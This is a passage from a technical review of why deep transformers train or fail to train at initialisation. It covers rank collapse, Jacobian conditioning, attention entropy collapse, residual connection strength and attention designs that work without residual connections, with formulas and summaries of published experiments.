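$Y^{(2)}$ is $1/T$ if token $t$ attends equally to everything, and 1 if it attends to a single token. Let $q$ be the average squared token length divided by $d$, and $p$ the average overlap between different tokens, so that $\rho=p/q$. Apart from factors for the scale of the weights, the width and the sequence length, their Result 2 is

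$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_Q}\right\|^2\;\propto\; q\,(q-p)^2\left[Y^{(2)}-2Y^{(3)}+\left(Y^{(2)}\right)^2\right].$$

The formula printed in their paper has $p$ in place of one factor of $q-p$ in the last term. This must be a slip, because the printed formula makes a squared length negative when the tokens are nearly orthogonal and one of them takes all the attention. Expanding the sum again gives the version above, and both of their conclusions still hold. The gradient is zero if $q=p$, which is rank collapse. It also tends to zero if $Y^{(2)}$ and $Y^{(3)}$ tend to zero, however different the tokens are.

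The second case arises when the initial query and key weights are small. Giorlandino and Goldt measure the scale of these weights by $\beta$, where attention scores in a sequence of $T$ tokens have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$. For nearly orthogonal tokens in an infinitely long sequence, attention stays spread out when $\beta$ is below $\sqrt2$. In sequences of realistic length, they expect the gradients to vanish cleanly only below about half that value, which matched their simulations with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

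Their derivation is exact only for the attention output, and only in the limit. For the loss itself, they have an upper bound and assume that one factor in it shrinks like $1/T$. They checked this assumption numerically.

This happens because an average of thousands of unrelated vectors is close to zero, and stays close to zero if its weights shift slightly. The small average also weakens the value gradients. The squared length of the averaged input is proportional to $p+(q-p)Y^{(2)}$, so in the first layer, where $p$ is near zero, the value and query gradients are both small. This agrees with the top row of the first table, where the two derivatives are about the same size. In later layers $p$ is larger, and the value gradients recover while the query and key gradients stay small.

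Ordinary transformers start with small query and key weights and train well. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that training nonetheless seems impossible, because small weights make the gradients vanish and large ones start the model in entropy collapse, where each token attends to a few others picked at random.

They answer that Result 2 holds only at initialisation, while all pairs of tokens have roughly the same overlap. The embeddings receive gradient through the residual connections in the first backward pass, whatever $\beta$ is. The resulting updates make some tokens more similar than others, so the calculation no longer applies. Real sequences are also finite, so the gradients are small but not zero.

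The paper does not test this explanation directly, for instance by freezing the embeddings, but its 60-layer runs support part of it. All the runs in the comparison with small weights used $\beta\approx0.02$, so attention was almost uniform in each. The model with residual strength 1 collapsed and failed, while those with strengths 1.5 and 2 learned. A model can therefore learn with nearly uniform attention as long as the residual path keeps tokens distinct. Without residual connections, the embeddings lose the direct route by which gradient reaches them, so the model can't learn this way either.

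### The rival account: a badly conditioned Jacobian

In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why attention needs residual connections. They argue that attention without a residual connection hinders training by making the network's Jacobian badly conditioned. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and it is badly conditioned when its largest singular value is far larger than its smallest.

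Bad conditioning slows gradient descent because the same learning rate applies to every direction. For a squared-error loss and a network that is approximately linear in its weights, each step multiplies the error along a direction with singular value $s$ by $1-\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To keep the error from growing in the steepest direction, $\eta$ must stay below $2/s_{\max}^2$. A direction with a singular value 1,000 times smaller than $s_{\max}$ then needs on the order of a million steps.

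A follow-up by Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, writes out what residual connections do to the Jacobian. Let $D_i$ and $E_i$ be the derivatives of the attention and MLP branches in layer $i$ with respect to their inputs. Let $S_\ell$ be the output of the attention branch in layer $\ell$, with weights $\theta_\ell$. Leaving out normalisation, the derivative of the network's output $F$ with respect to those weights is

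$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_\ell}=\left[\prod_{i=L}^{\ell+1}(E_i+I)(D_i+I)\right](E_\ell+I)\,\frac{\partial S_\ell}{\partial\theta_\ell}$$

with residual connections, and

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_\ell}=\left[\prod_{i=L}^{\ell+1}E_iD_i\right]E_\ell\,\frac{\partial S_\ell}{\partial\theta_\ell}$$

without them. In the second product, any direction that one layer nearly erases is nearly lost for good. In the first, the identity gives it another way through.

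In the three-token example with fixed attention weights, each layer's derivative has singular values 1 (for the mean) and 1/4 (for the differences). After five layers their ratio is $4^5=1{,}024$. Adding the identity changes the values to 2 and 1.25, which reduces the five-layer ratio to about 10.5. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) had already observed that if attention is exactly uniform, only $d$ of the $Td$ singular values are nonzero. For a sequence of 128 tokens, that is one in 128.

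Adding the identity can make the conditioning worse when a branch's derivative has an eigenvalue near $-1$, because the two nearly cancel. *Always Skip Attention* includes a proposition that residual connections improve conditioning, but the proposition excludes this case by assuming that a certain product of weights and tokens is positive semi-definite, which random weights generally don't satisfy. The proof also compares upper bounds on two condition numbers, which can't establish which number is larger.

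The paper's other main proposition has a similar limitation. For attention without softmax, it bounds the output's condition number by a constant times the cube of the input's condition number. For a linear MLP, the bound is a constant times the input's condition number. These upper bounds allow attention's output to be much worse conditioned than an MLP's, but they don't show that it is.

The experimental evidence is stronger. In a trained vision transformer (ViT), which treats patches of an image as tokens, Ji and colleagues measured the condition number of the attention and feedforward branches' outputs, each with and without its residual connection. It was close to a million for attention without the residual connection and around a thousand in the other three cases.

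They then trained small 12-layer versions of this model from scratch:

- On CIFAR-10, removing the MLP residuals cost about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and removing the attention residuals cost about 22.
- On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the model without attention residuals learned slowly and diverged after 30 epochs.
- ConvMixer, an image model that mixes patches by convolution instead of attention, changed by less than 0.2 points when they removed its residual connections.

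The last comparison is some evidence that attention causes the problem, but ConvMixer also differs from a ViT in using batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm. Removing MLP residuals did little harm, but it may do more in deeper models. Everett found that the Jacobian of a 48-layer feedforward network, which has no attention, loses most of its effective rank without residual connections.

Ji and colleagues extend their analysis from single branches to the whole network using two assumptions that they do not prove. The first is that the network's Jacobian is no worse conditioned than its worst sub-block. The second is that the conditioning of a sub-block's output is a fair proxy for that of its Jacobian. *Cutting the Skip* and *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) also make the first assumption, though *Cutting the Skip* acknowledges that it does not always hold.

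Sub-blocks that are well conditioned individually can be badly conditioned together. Suppose two sub-blocks have one weight each, and that their effects on a two-dimensional output are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.001)$. Each is perfectly conditioned on its own, but together they form a matrix with a condition number of about 2,000, because the two weights have almost the same effect. *Cutting the Skip* excludes such cases by assuming that different blocks affect the output in sufficiently different ways, but does not verify this. The assumption is especially doubtful in a collapsing network, because the later layers squeeze the effects of all the earlier ones towards the same few directions.

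Ji and colleagues offer indirect support for their assumptions by modifying images so that the input tokens are better conditioned. In a larger ViT trained on ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 81.0% to as much as 81.4%. But the strongest modification, which gave the best conditioning, left accuracy at 81.0%. Perhaps it distorted the images too much, but the result shows that better conditioning doesn't reliably mean better performance.

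### Where the two accounts differ

Rank collapse and poor conditioning can describe the same failure. Under exact collapse, the query and key gradients are zero whatever the error, so the Jacobian has singular values of zero and an infinite condition number. The thousandfold gap between value and query derivatives at $\rho=0.99$ is also a case of poor conditioning. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) attributes the harm from removing attention residuals to rank collapse, while Ji and colleagues attribute it to poor conditioning and suggest that earlier remedies for collapse worked because they improved conditioning.

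Bad conditioning is a broader problem than similarity between tokens. Tokens can be orthogonal on average and still vary in only a few of their 512 dimensions, which gives a low $\rho$ but a very large condition number. Everett's feedforward networks don't mix tokens, yet the rank of their initial Jacobian predicted which of them would train on CIFAR-10.

The condition number is a poor indicator of collapse. If 128 tokens of width 512 have $\rho=0.99$ and their remaining differences are spread evenly over all directions, their matrix has a condition number of only a little over 200. That is lower than the value of about a thousand that Ji and colleagues measured in a healthy ViT. The two models have different shapes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no single threshold will separate trainable models from untrainable ones.

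The accounts also predict different training curves. A collapsed model should learn the output frequencies and then stall, whereas a badly conditioned one should keep improving slowly and may become unstable. The ViT results look more like the second pattern. A model that learns for 30 epochs before diverging was not stuck at initialisation, and one that loses 22 points on CIFAR-10 has still learned a great deal. But image classification is an easy test for a collapsed model, because an average over all the patches may be enough to recognise many objects. The masked-word task on which Giorlandino and Goldt's collapsed model failed is harder to do from an average.

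Changing the optimiser gives more direct evidence. *Cutting the Skip* removed all the residual connections from a 12-layer ViT and trained it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With AdamW it reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary model. With SOAP, which also accounts for correlations between the gradients of different weights, it reached 77.0%, although SOAP did not improve the ordinary model. The network without residual connections evidently had useful gradients that AdamW used badly, so conditioning seems the better explanation for this model.

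A cleaner test would vary only the value and output maps. Random orthogonal maps and random Gaussian maps of the same scale give the same token similarity on average, so the collapse account predicts little difference between them. Their conditioning differs greatly, since an orthogonal matrix has a condition number of 1, while that of a square Gaussian matrix typically grows in proportion to its width. The initialisation in *Cutting the Skip* uses orthogonal value and output maps, but it also changes the query and key weights, so its success does not show which account is right.

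## How strong must residual connections be, and how large the query and key weights?

The residual strength $\alpha$ and the scale $\beta$ of the initial query and key weights, both chosen before training, largely determine whether a transformer's tokens stay distinct. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate how both values affect the tokens and present the results in a trainability diagram, which marks the pairs of values from which a deep model should be able to learn. If $\beta$ is too large, each token attends to a few others chosen more or less at random. If $\beta$ is small, attention averages over many tokens, and the residual connections must be strong enough to keep the tokens distinct.

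### Attention scores as random energies

Take one token $t$ and its scores $a_{t1},\dots,a_{tT}$ with every token in the sequence. Before training these scores are random because the weights are, and in a wide model they are close to Gaussian. With Giorlandino and Goldt's scaling, two scores in the same row have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_{ts},a_{tu})=\beta^2\log T\;q_{tt}\,q_{su}.$$

Suppose every token has the same squared length $q$ and every pair the same overlap $p$. The variance of a score is then $\beta^2q^2\log T$, and the covariance of two different scores is $\beta^2qp\log T$. So each score is the sum of a part that the whole row shares, which the softmax cancels, and an independent part. What remains is $T$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation

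$$g\sqrt{\log T},\qquad g=\beta\sqrt{q(q-p)}.$$

Statistical physicists know this problem as the random energy model, in which a system has a huge number of possible states with random energies. The probabilities of the states are a softmax of their negative energies divided by the temperature. At high temperature the system spreads over very many states, and below a critical temperature it freezes into the few with the lowest energy. Large query and key weights correspond to a low temperature.

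A counting argument locates the critical point. Among $T$ Gaussian scores of this size, about $T^{\,1-y^2/(2g^2)}$ lie near the value $y\log T$. Each of them contributes $e^{y\log T}=T^y$ to the sum in the softmax, so together they contribute

$$T^{\,1+y-y^2/(2g^2)}.$$

This is largest at $y=g^2$, where the number of tokens is $T^{\,1-g^2/2}$. If $g$ is below $\sqrt2$, that number grows with the length of the sequence, and no single token matters much. If $g$ is above $\sqrt2$, the exponent is negative, which means that a typical row has no scores that high. The few highest scores that do exist then take nearly all the attention. Setting $g=\sqrt2$ gives the critical value

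$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

The scaling includes the factor $\sqrt{\log T}$ because the largest of $T$ Gaussian numbers grows at that rate. Without this factor, the critical weight scale would change with sequence length.

Attention below $\beta_c$ is only loosely "near-uniform". In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the formula $T^{1-g^2/2}$ gives about 790 effective tokens for $g=0.5$ but only 45 for $g=1$. Each weight still tends to zero as the sequence gets longer, which is enough to make the output behave like a plain average.

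Standard initialisation falls on the near-uniform side of the threshold. If the query and key weights have variance $1/d$ and the tokens have unit-variance entries, the scores have a standard deviation of 1. For 2,048 tokens this gives $\beta\approx0.36$, well below the critical $\sqrt2$ for orthogonal tokens. But because a score is a product of a query and a key, doubling both sets of weights quadruples it, which is just enough to cross the threshold.

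The threshold also rises as tokens become more alike. With $q=1$ it is $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$, which is 2 at a token similarity of 0.5 and 14 at 0.99. As its tokens collapse, a model therefore moves further into the near-uniform regime, and larger query and key weights in its last layers are unlikely to reverse this.

### When attention is too concentrated

The entropy of a row of attention measures how many tokens share it:

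$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_t)=-\sum_s A_{ts}\log A_{ts}.$$

Attention entropy is $\log T$ for uniform attention and zero if one token receives all the weight. In the random energy model, it is about $(1-g^2/2)\log T$ below the threshold and negligible compared with $\log T$ above it. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, introduced the term entropy collapse for pathologically low attention entropy. They studied models during training, where a drop in entropy tended to accompany an oscillating or diverging loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

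That is only a correlation, so Zhai and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and at a chosen epoch divided the softmax temperature by ten, which makes all the scores ten times larger. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the drop was milder and the model recovered, though its final accuracy was lower. They explain the difference by the curvature of the loss. The early change pushed the largest curvature above the level at which gradient steps overshoot, and the late one didn't. Concentrated attention can evidently destabilise training, but a sudden tenfold change in a running model is harsher than starting with large weights.

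Entropy collapse is roughly the opposite of rank collapse. The attention matrix keeps a high rank, because different tokens attend to different places, and the gradients tend to be large. A small change in the query and key weights can switch a token's attention from one position to another, which makes the token's output jump. This is why Giorlandino and Goldt count the regime above $\beta_c$ as a failure even though they say the signal survives there.

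Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the entropy. If $\sigma=\|W_KW_Q^\top\|\,\|XX^\top\|$, with both norms being largest singular values, and $\kappa=e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_t)\ge\log\left(1+(T-1)\kappa\right)+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\kappa}{1+(T-1)\kappa}.$$

For 128 tokens, the lower bound on entropy is 4.85 at $\sigma=0$, 2.9 at $\sigma=5$ and 0.06 at $\sigma=10$. Some inputs attain the bound, so large weights allow entropy collapse but don't force it. For random tokens of width 512 and standard weights, $\sigma$ is above 100 even after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the bound is practically zero. The actual entropy of such a model is about 4.4, close to the maximum. The random energy calculation is much more informative here because it describes typical weights instead of the worst case.

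Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number. The model can still represent the same functions, so any benefit must come from easier training, not greater capacity. The ordinary vision transformer diverged in seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam and without the pre-norm layers, it trained in all eight and averaged 81.4% accuracy. However, σReparam changes every linear layer, so this comparison cannot show that the query and key weights were responsible.

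### How fast the tokens merge when attention is near-uniform

Below $\beta_c$, attention gives every token nearly the same average, and the residual connection is what keeps the tokens apart. Ignore the MLPs and let the sequence be long. The average of many tokens with overlap $p$ has squared length $p$. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the factor by which the random value and output maps multiply squared lengths. These maps also make the branch's output uncorrelated with its input, so the residual path and the branch simply add:

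$$q'=\alpha^2q+\sigma_v^2p,\qquad p'=\alpha^2p+\sigma_v^2p.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $q'-p'=\alpha^2(q-p)$. Since $\rho/(1-\rho)=p/(q-p)$,

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'}=\left(1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\alpha^2}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Each layer multiplies $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by the same factor. Normalising the tokens after the addition divides $q$ and $p$ by the same number, so it doesn't change this factor.

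With $\alpha=\sigma_v=1$ the factor is 2. A token similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.18 after one layer, then 0.31, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.78. Ten layers take it past 0.99. Stronger residual connections delay this:

| Residual strength $\alpha$ | Factor per layer | Layers from $\rho=0.1$ to $\rho=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.44 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 31 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 113 |

No finite $\alpha$ stops the collapse in this calculation, because the factor is always above 1. The required strength of the residual connections therefore depends on the number of layers.

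### Scaling the branches with depth

Multiplying each branch by $1/\sqrt L$ in a model of $L$ layers divides $\sigma_v^2$ by $L$. With $\alpha=\sigma_v=1$, the factor for the whole network is then

$$\left(1+\frac1L\right)^L,$$

which is 2.52 for 6 layers, 2.70 for 60 and never more than $e\approx2.72$. A starting similarity of 0.1 ends at about 0.23 however deep the network is. The exponent of one half is also the smallest that works. If the branches shrink only as $L^{-1/4}$, the factor for 60 layers is around 1,500, and it keeps growing with depth.

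Noci and colleagues used this scaling to keep token representations distinct in their translation models. It weakens every branch, so each layer of a very deep model changes its input only a little, but the combined change from all the layers is still about as large as the input. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) build on a similar principle. They derive formulas for the mean and variance of the activations and gradients at each point of a transformer, then choose the initial weights and branch scales so that the activations and gradients keep unit size. According to them, this makes it possible to train models with 1,000 layers.

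When normalisation follows the addition, multiplying the branches by $1/\sqrt L$ is the same as setting the residual strength $\alpha$ to $\sqrt L$, which would be about 7.7 for 60 layers.

### The diagram and the 60-layer runs

Giorlandino and Goldt's full calculation includes the MLPs and the normalisation, and its diagram has three regions. The tokens collapse when $\beta$ is small and the residual connections are weak. Attention collapses onto a few tokens when $\beta$ is large. A model should be able to learn when $\beta$ is small and the residual strength $\alpha$ is large enough.

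Their 60-layer BERT experiments at $\beta\approx0.02$ are consistent with this: the model failed to learn at residual strength 1 but learned at strengths 1.5 and 2. All the runs used the same architecture, data and number of trainable weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure at strength 1.

Three values of $\alpha$ do little to test the diagram's precision. They place the true boundary between 1 and 1.5 for this model, so a theory could misplace it substantially and still classify all three runs correctly.

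The attention-only formula would not have classified these models correctly. With $\sigma_v=1$, it predicts a token similarity of 0.99 after 31 layers at $\alpha=2$, yet that model trained. The formula leaves out several things that could explain the discrepancy, including the MLPs, value weights of a different size, and normalisation of a branch's input, which lets the residual path outgrow the branches when $\alpha$ is above 1. So the formula helps explain why depth matters and what changing $\alpha$ does, but it can't reliably locate the boundary of trainability in a particular model. For the same reason, $\alpha=\sqrt L$ looks like a cautious choice, and it is much larger than this model needed.

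### A second theory, with two exponents

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, had already followed $q$ and $p$ through complete transformer layers. Their model has one attention head and a two-layer tanh MLP. They multiply each branch by a number, here called $\gamma$, and the residual path by $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, so the residual strength in the terms used so far is $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}/\gamma$.

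The tanh MLPs can push tokens apart, so they can balance attention, which pulls tokens together. In a simulated 16-layer network with 256 tokens, $\gamma=1/\sqrt8$ and MLP weights of standard deviation $\sigma_w/\sqrt d$, the tokens collapsed onto one direction for $\sigma_w=1$. For $\sigma_w=5$, they settled at equal distances from one another. The transition occurs at around $\sigma_w=2$. The two behaviours match the ordered and chaotic phases of plain networks. The chaotic phase keeps tokens distinct, but it also gives similar inputs unrelated representations.

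To measure the distance from this boundary, Cowsik and colleagues define an angle exponent,

$$\lambda_a=\log\frac{1-\rho'}{1-\rho}$$

for one layer acting on nearly identical tokens. A negative value means exponential collapse and a positive value means chaos. At $\lambda_a=0$ the tokens still converge, but their distance falls only in proportion to $1/L$. For attention without MLPs, on tokens of unit variance, the exponent is $\log(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $-\gamma^2$ when $\gamma$ is small. Over $L$ layers with $\gamma=1/\sqrt L$ this adds up to $-1$, which is the total factor of $e$ from before. Cowsik and colleagues make the same connection and offer it as an explanation for the success of $1/\sqrt L$ scaling.

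The gradient exponent $\lambda_g$ sets how fast gradients grow or shrink with depth $L$: the squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input scales as $e^{\lambda_gL}$. In plain fully connected networks, a single number, $\chi_1$, determines both whether inputs converge and whether gradients vanish or explode. In a transformer, the boundary between collapsing and non-collapsing tokens differs from the boundary between vanishing and exploding gradients. This gives four phases, including one where tokens collapse while gradients explode.

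Attention averages away a change that affects one token but passes on a change that all tokens share. If the MLPs are strong enough to undo the averaging and hold $\lambda_a$ at zero, they also amplify the shared changes, which attention has not weakened, and the gradients grow. So keeping $\lambda_g$ at zero takes smaller MLP weights than keeping $\lambda_a$ at zero. The two conditions nearly agree only when $\gamma$ is small. Cowsik and colleagues infer that deeper models need weaker branches.

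### How well the exponents predicted training

Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer image models of width 64 on Food-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 food categories. They varied $\gamma$ from just above 0 to 0.95 and $\sigma_w$ from 0.2 to 4, and trained every model for 15 epochs with Adam at the same learning rate. The lowest loss reached at a given value of either exponent rose as that exponent moved away from zero. Some models with one exponent near zero still did badly because the other exponent was not. The worst models ended with a loss of about $\ln 101\approx4.6$, which is the loss from ignoring the image and guessing uniformly.

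They then predicted the final test loss from the larger of $|\lambda_a|$ and $|\lambda_g|$, each multiplied by a fitted weight, plus a fitted constant. They call the fit excellent but give no error or correlation, and they mention no held-out runs. The plotted relationship is tight at low losses, but it has to flatten at chance level, where models with very different exponents perform equally badly.

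They conclude from this that $\lambda_a=\lambda_g=0$ is necessary and sufficient for good training, but one small architecture on one dataset cannot establish that. In particular, they tried only one learning rate, and a model with large or small gradients might do better at a different one. Because the two exponents vanish together only for weak branches, the results may also partly reflect a simpler rule, that weak branches train more easily in this setting. The experiment still tests initialisation theory more extensively than the BERT runs do, because it covers a range of settings and includes partial as well as complete failures.

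The two theories also disagree about concentrated attention. Cowsik and colleagues assume that the sum in the softmax is close to its average, which holds as long as no token dominates. Their formulas imply that the squared attention weights in a row add up to

$$Y^{(2)}=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-s^2(1-\rho)}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For long sequences this jumps from near 0 to near 1 at $g=1$. In the random energy model, $Y^{(2)}$ stays near 0 until $g=\sqrt2$. Giorlandino and Goldt's treatment is the better one for large query and key weights, since the assumption about the sum breaks down there. For small weights the two agree, and near complete collapse the assumption becomes exact because all the scores are the same.

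### Finite models and causal masks

All these calculations describe very wide models, and the threshold at $\beta_c$ is sharp only for very long sequences. In real models, the change from near-uniform attention to entropy collapse is spread over a broad range. $Y^{(2)}$ sums the squares of the attention weights, and squaring a weight has the effect of doubling its score, so the sum reaches the threshold at half the usual scale, $g=\sqrt2/2$. Below that point, $Y^{(2)}$ falls with sequence length $T$ as $T^{\,g^2-1}$, and between there and $\sqrt2$ it typically falls as $T^{-(\sqrt2-g)^2}$. Making a sequence 1,000 times longer reduces $Y^{(2)}$ about 180-fold at $g=0.5$, but only about threefold at $g=1$. This is why the clean results hold only up to about half of $\beta_c$.

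At finite width, cosine similarity varies between pairs of tokens, whereas the theory gives every pair the same value. Two random tokens of width 64, for example, typically have a similarity of around ±0.125. In Cowsik and colleagues' simulations, the average similarity followed the prediction closely through 16 layers, but the distribution across pairs became skewed, with $1-\rho$ roughly log-normal. They also tested unequal starting similarities by splitting the tokens into two groups, with a similarity of 0.75 within a group and 0.5 between groups. The layers of a random network gradually removed the difference.

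A causal mask permanently breaks the assumption that all pairs of tokens are equally similar. Suppose the tokens start out orthogonal, each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and there is no residual connection. After one layer, the tokens at positions $s<t$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{s/t}$. For positions 900 and 1,000 that is 0.95, because their averages share 900 tokens. For positions 1 and 1,000 it is 0.03. The average over all pairs is about two thirds, even though neighbouring tokens late in the sequence are already almost identical, so it makes sense to measure $\rho$ separately for the last part of the sequence.

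How concentrated attention is also depends on position. The first few tokens have few others to attend to, so scores of the same size can concentrate the fifth token's attention on one token but leave the last token's attention spread over hundreds.

Cowsik and colleagues measured both exponents numerically in networks with a causal mask, where their formulas don't apply. Both tended to be higher than without the mask, so the boundaries moved to smaller MLP weights and weaker branches. The phases kept the same general layout, and the gradient condition still required smaller MLP weights than the angle condition. They did not report training runs with the mask, so there is less evidence that the exponents predict trainability in GPT-style models.

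### Are residual connections enough?

The lower bound in *Lambda-Skip Connections* (λ is the residual strength) is the closest thing to a guarantee that residual connections are strong enough, but it is weak if its factor per layer, $a<1$, stays fixed. With $a=0.9$, 60 layers may leave less than 0.2% of the squared distance between tokens. To preserve a constant share at any depth, $a$ has to approach 1 as the network gets deeper. With $a=1-1/L$, the bound guarantees that about $1/e$ of the squared distance is left after $L$ layers, by the same arithmetic as for branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. The bound and the signal propagation theories therefore both require residual strength to grow with depth, and neither guarantees that a strength of 1 is safe in general.

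Alman and Song (2025) argue in a preprint, *Only Large Weights (And Not Skip Connections) Can Prevent the Perils of Rank Collapse*, that residual connections are not enough to prevent the problems of rank collapse. They show that if the weights are small, a single layer can closely approximate a network of attention layers, even one with residual connections. They call this layer collapse. Intuitively, small query and key weights produce attention that hardly depends on the input. Each layer then applies a nearly fixed linear map, and a stack of linear maps is also a linear map.

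But layer collapse is a different problem from the one that stopped the 60-layer BERT with residual strength 1 from training. It limits which functions a network can compute while its weights are small, even if the tokens remain distinct. Training can remove this limit by increasing the query and key weights. The BERT models that learned from $\beta\approx0.02$ began with almost uniform attention, and it did them no lasting harm. The argument is more relevant to a modified transformer whose query and key weights are frozen at small values.

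## Can a transformer be trained with no residual connections?

Transformers can be trained without residual connections, but deep ones need something to replace them. Researchers have tried changing the attention formula, the initial weights and the optimiser. Many of these changes restore, in another form, the direct path from each token to itself that residual connections provide.

### Attention matrices that cancel

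He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, worked out which attention matrices would keep tokens distinct through any number of layers. They considered language models with a causal mask, and at first left out the MLPs. If the product $W_VW_O$ is orthogonal in every layer, it rotates all the tokens together and leaves the angles between them unchanged. The token overlaps $\Sigma_\ell=X^\ell (X^\ell)^\top/d$ then depend only on the attention matrices:

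$$\Sigma_\ell=(A_\ell\cdots A_1)\,\Sigma_0\,(A_\ell\cdots A_1)^\top.$$

Setting every $A$ to the identity would preserve the overlaps exactly. But softmax gets close to the identity only when each token's score with itself is far larger than its scores with other tokens. Small changes to the query and key weights then have almost no effect, so the attention matrix would stay near the identity throughout training.

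He and colleagues instead chose matrices that mix tokens but largely cancel one another. They first pick the overlaps they want after each layer and write them as $\Sigma_\ell=L_\ell L_\ell^\top$, where $L_\ell$ is lower triangular. They then set

$$A_\ell=L_\ell L_{\ell-1}^{-1},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad A_\ell\cdots A_1=L_\ell L_0^{-1}.$$

Tokens with random embeddings start out nearly orthogonal, so $L_0$ is close to the identity and the overlaps after layer $\ell$ have the chosen values.

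For example, suppose two orthogonal tokens should have a similarity of 0.5 after one layer and 0.8 after two. The attention matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.45&0.69\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lowering token similarity from 0.8 back to 0.5 would require a weight of about −0.65 on the first token, and softmax cannot produce negative weights. Similarity can therefore only rise in this design, but the designer chooses how much.

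With many layers, each layer raises the similarity only slightly. For example, raising it from 0.40 to 0.42 requires a weight of only 0.02 on the first token and 0.99 on the second. So the attention matrices start close to the identity but not equal to it.

He et al. tried two sets of target similarities between tokens. In U-SPA (uniform signal-preserving attention), every pair of tokens has the same similarity, which rises to 0.8 by the last layer. In E-SPA, the exponential version, the similarity of tokens $t$ and $s$ is $e^{-\delta|t-s|}$, and $\delta$ falls to 0.005 by the last layer. Neighbouring tokens then have a similarity of 0.995, while tokens 500 positions apart have 0.08. The average over a 512-token sequence is about 0.5. E-SPA trained best, so a transformer can evidently train even when some pairs of tokens have a similarity close to 1.

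The rows of these matrices don't sum to one (0.5 and 0.87 add up to 1.37), so softmax alone cannot produce them. He and colleagues add a fixed bias matrix $B$ to the scores and multiply each row by a fixed number, collected in a diagonal matrix $D$:

$$A=D\;\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B\right).$$

Training starts with $W_Q=0$, which makes the first term zero and leaves exactly the intended matrix. $W_Q$ still receives gradient because $W_K$ is random, so attention can come to depend on the input. $D$ and $B$ stay fixed, so the repaired model and an ordinary transformer can represent slightly different sets of functions.

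He and colleagues also tested a simpler method, Value-SkipInit, which replaces $A$ with $aI+bA$, where $a$ and $b$ are trainable and start at 1 and 0. They acknowledge that this adds a residual connection around the mixing step, and they treat it as a baseline.

### Deep language models that train slowly

He and colleagues ran their main tests on 36-layer models, trained with the Adam optimiser on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without residual connections or any repair, the training loss levelled off at around 7.5, even with normalisation. It also levelled off there when they adjusted the MLPs' activation functions to preserve similarities between inputs, which points to attention as the cause. With the same adjusted activations but no residual connections or normalisation, the loss reached 2.79 for E-SPA, 2.99 for U-SPA and 3.26 for Value-SkipInit.

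The plateau looks like what rank collapse should produce. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a model stuck at 7.5 has learned something, most likely how common each token is. This is an inference, because He and colleagues don't report the loss of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

One version of E-SPA, with sigmoid activation functions in the MLPs, also failed, and its loss stayed at 7.4. A likely reason is that sigmoid outputs are always positive, so the outputs for different tokens share a large component. For inputs of unit variance, one wide random layer of sigmoid units gives orthogonal tokens a similarity of about 0.85, compared with about 0.19 for GELU, a more common activation function that E-SPA handled well. E-SPA's construction doesn't account for the MLPs' effect on token similarity, and with sigmoid units that effect is probably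 too large to ignore.

They also trained E-SPA models of three depths without residual connections or normalisation, and recorded the training loss at three points:

| Training steps | 36 layers | 72 layers | 108 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

The deeper models learned more slowly, but the 72-layer model eventually overtook the 36-layer one and the 108-layer model nearly caught up with it. Models overfitted this dataset, so the table shows that deep models can train but not that they predict new text any better.

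On C4, a much larger collection of web text, a 32-layer E-SPA model without residual connections needed about five times as many steps as a standard transformer to reach the same loss. An experimenter who trained both models for the standard number of steps would see a clearly higher loss from the E-SPA model, even though it could match the standard transformer with more training.

Residual connections seem to do more than prevent rank collapse. When He and colleagues combined E-SPA with weighted residual connections, the model matched the standard transformer's training speed, even without normalisation. E-SPA already kept the tokens distinct, so preventing collapse cannot explain the extra speed. He and colleagues point out that convolutional networks without residual connections showed a similar slowdown, and that second-order optimisers, the family that includes SOAP, removed it. This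 fits the view that residual connections also improve the conditioning of the Jacobian.

### Shaped attention and simplified blocks

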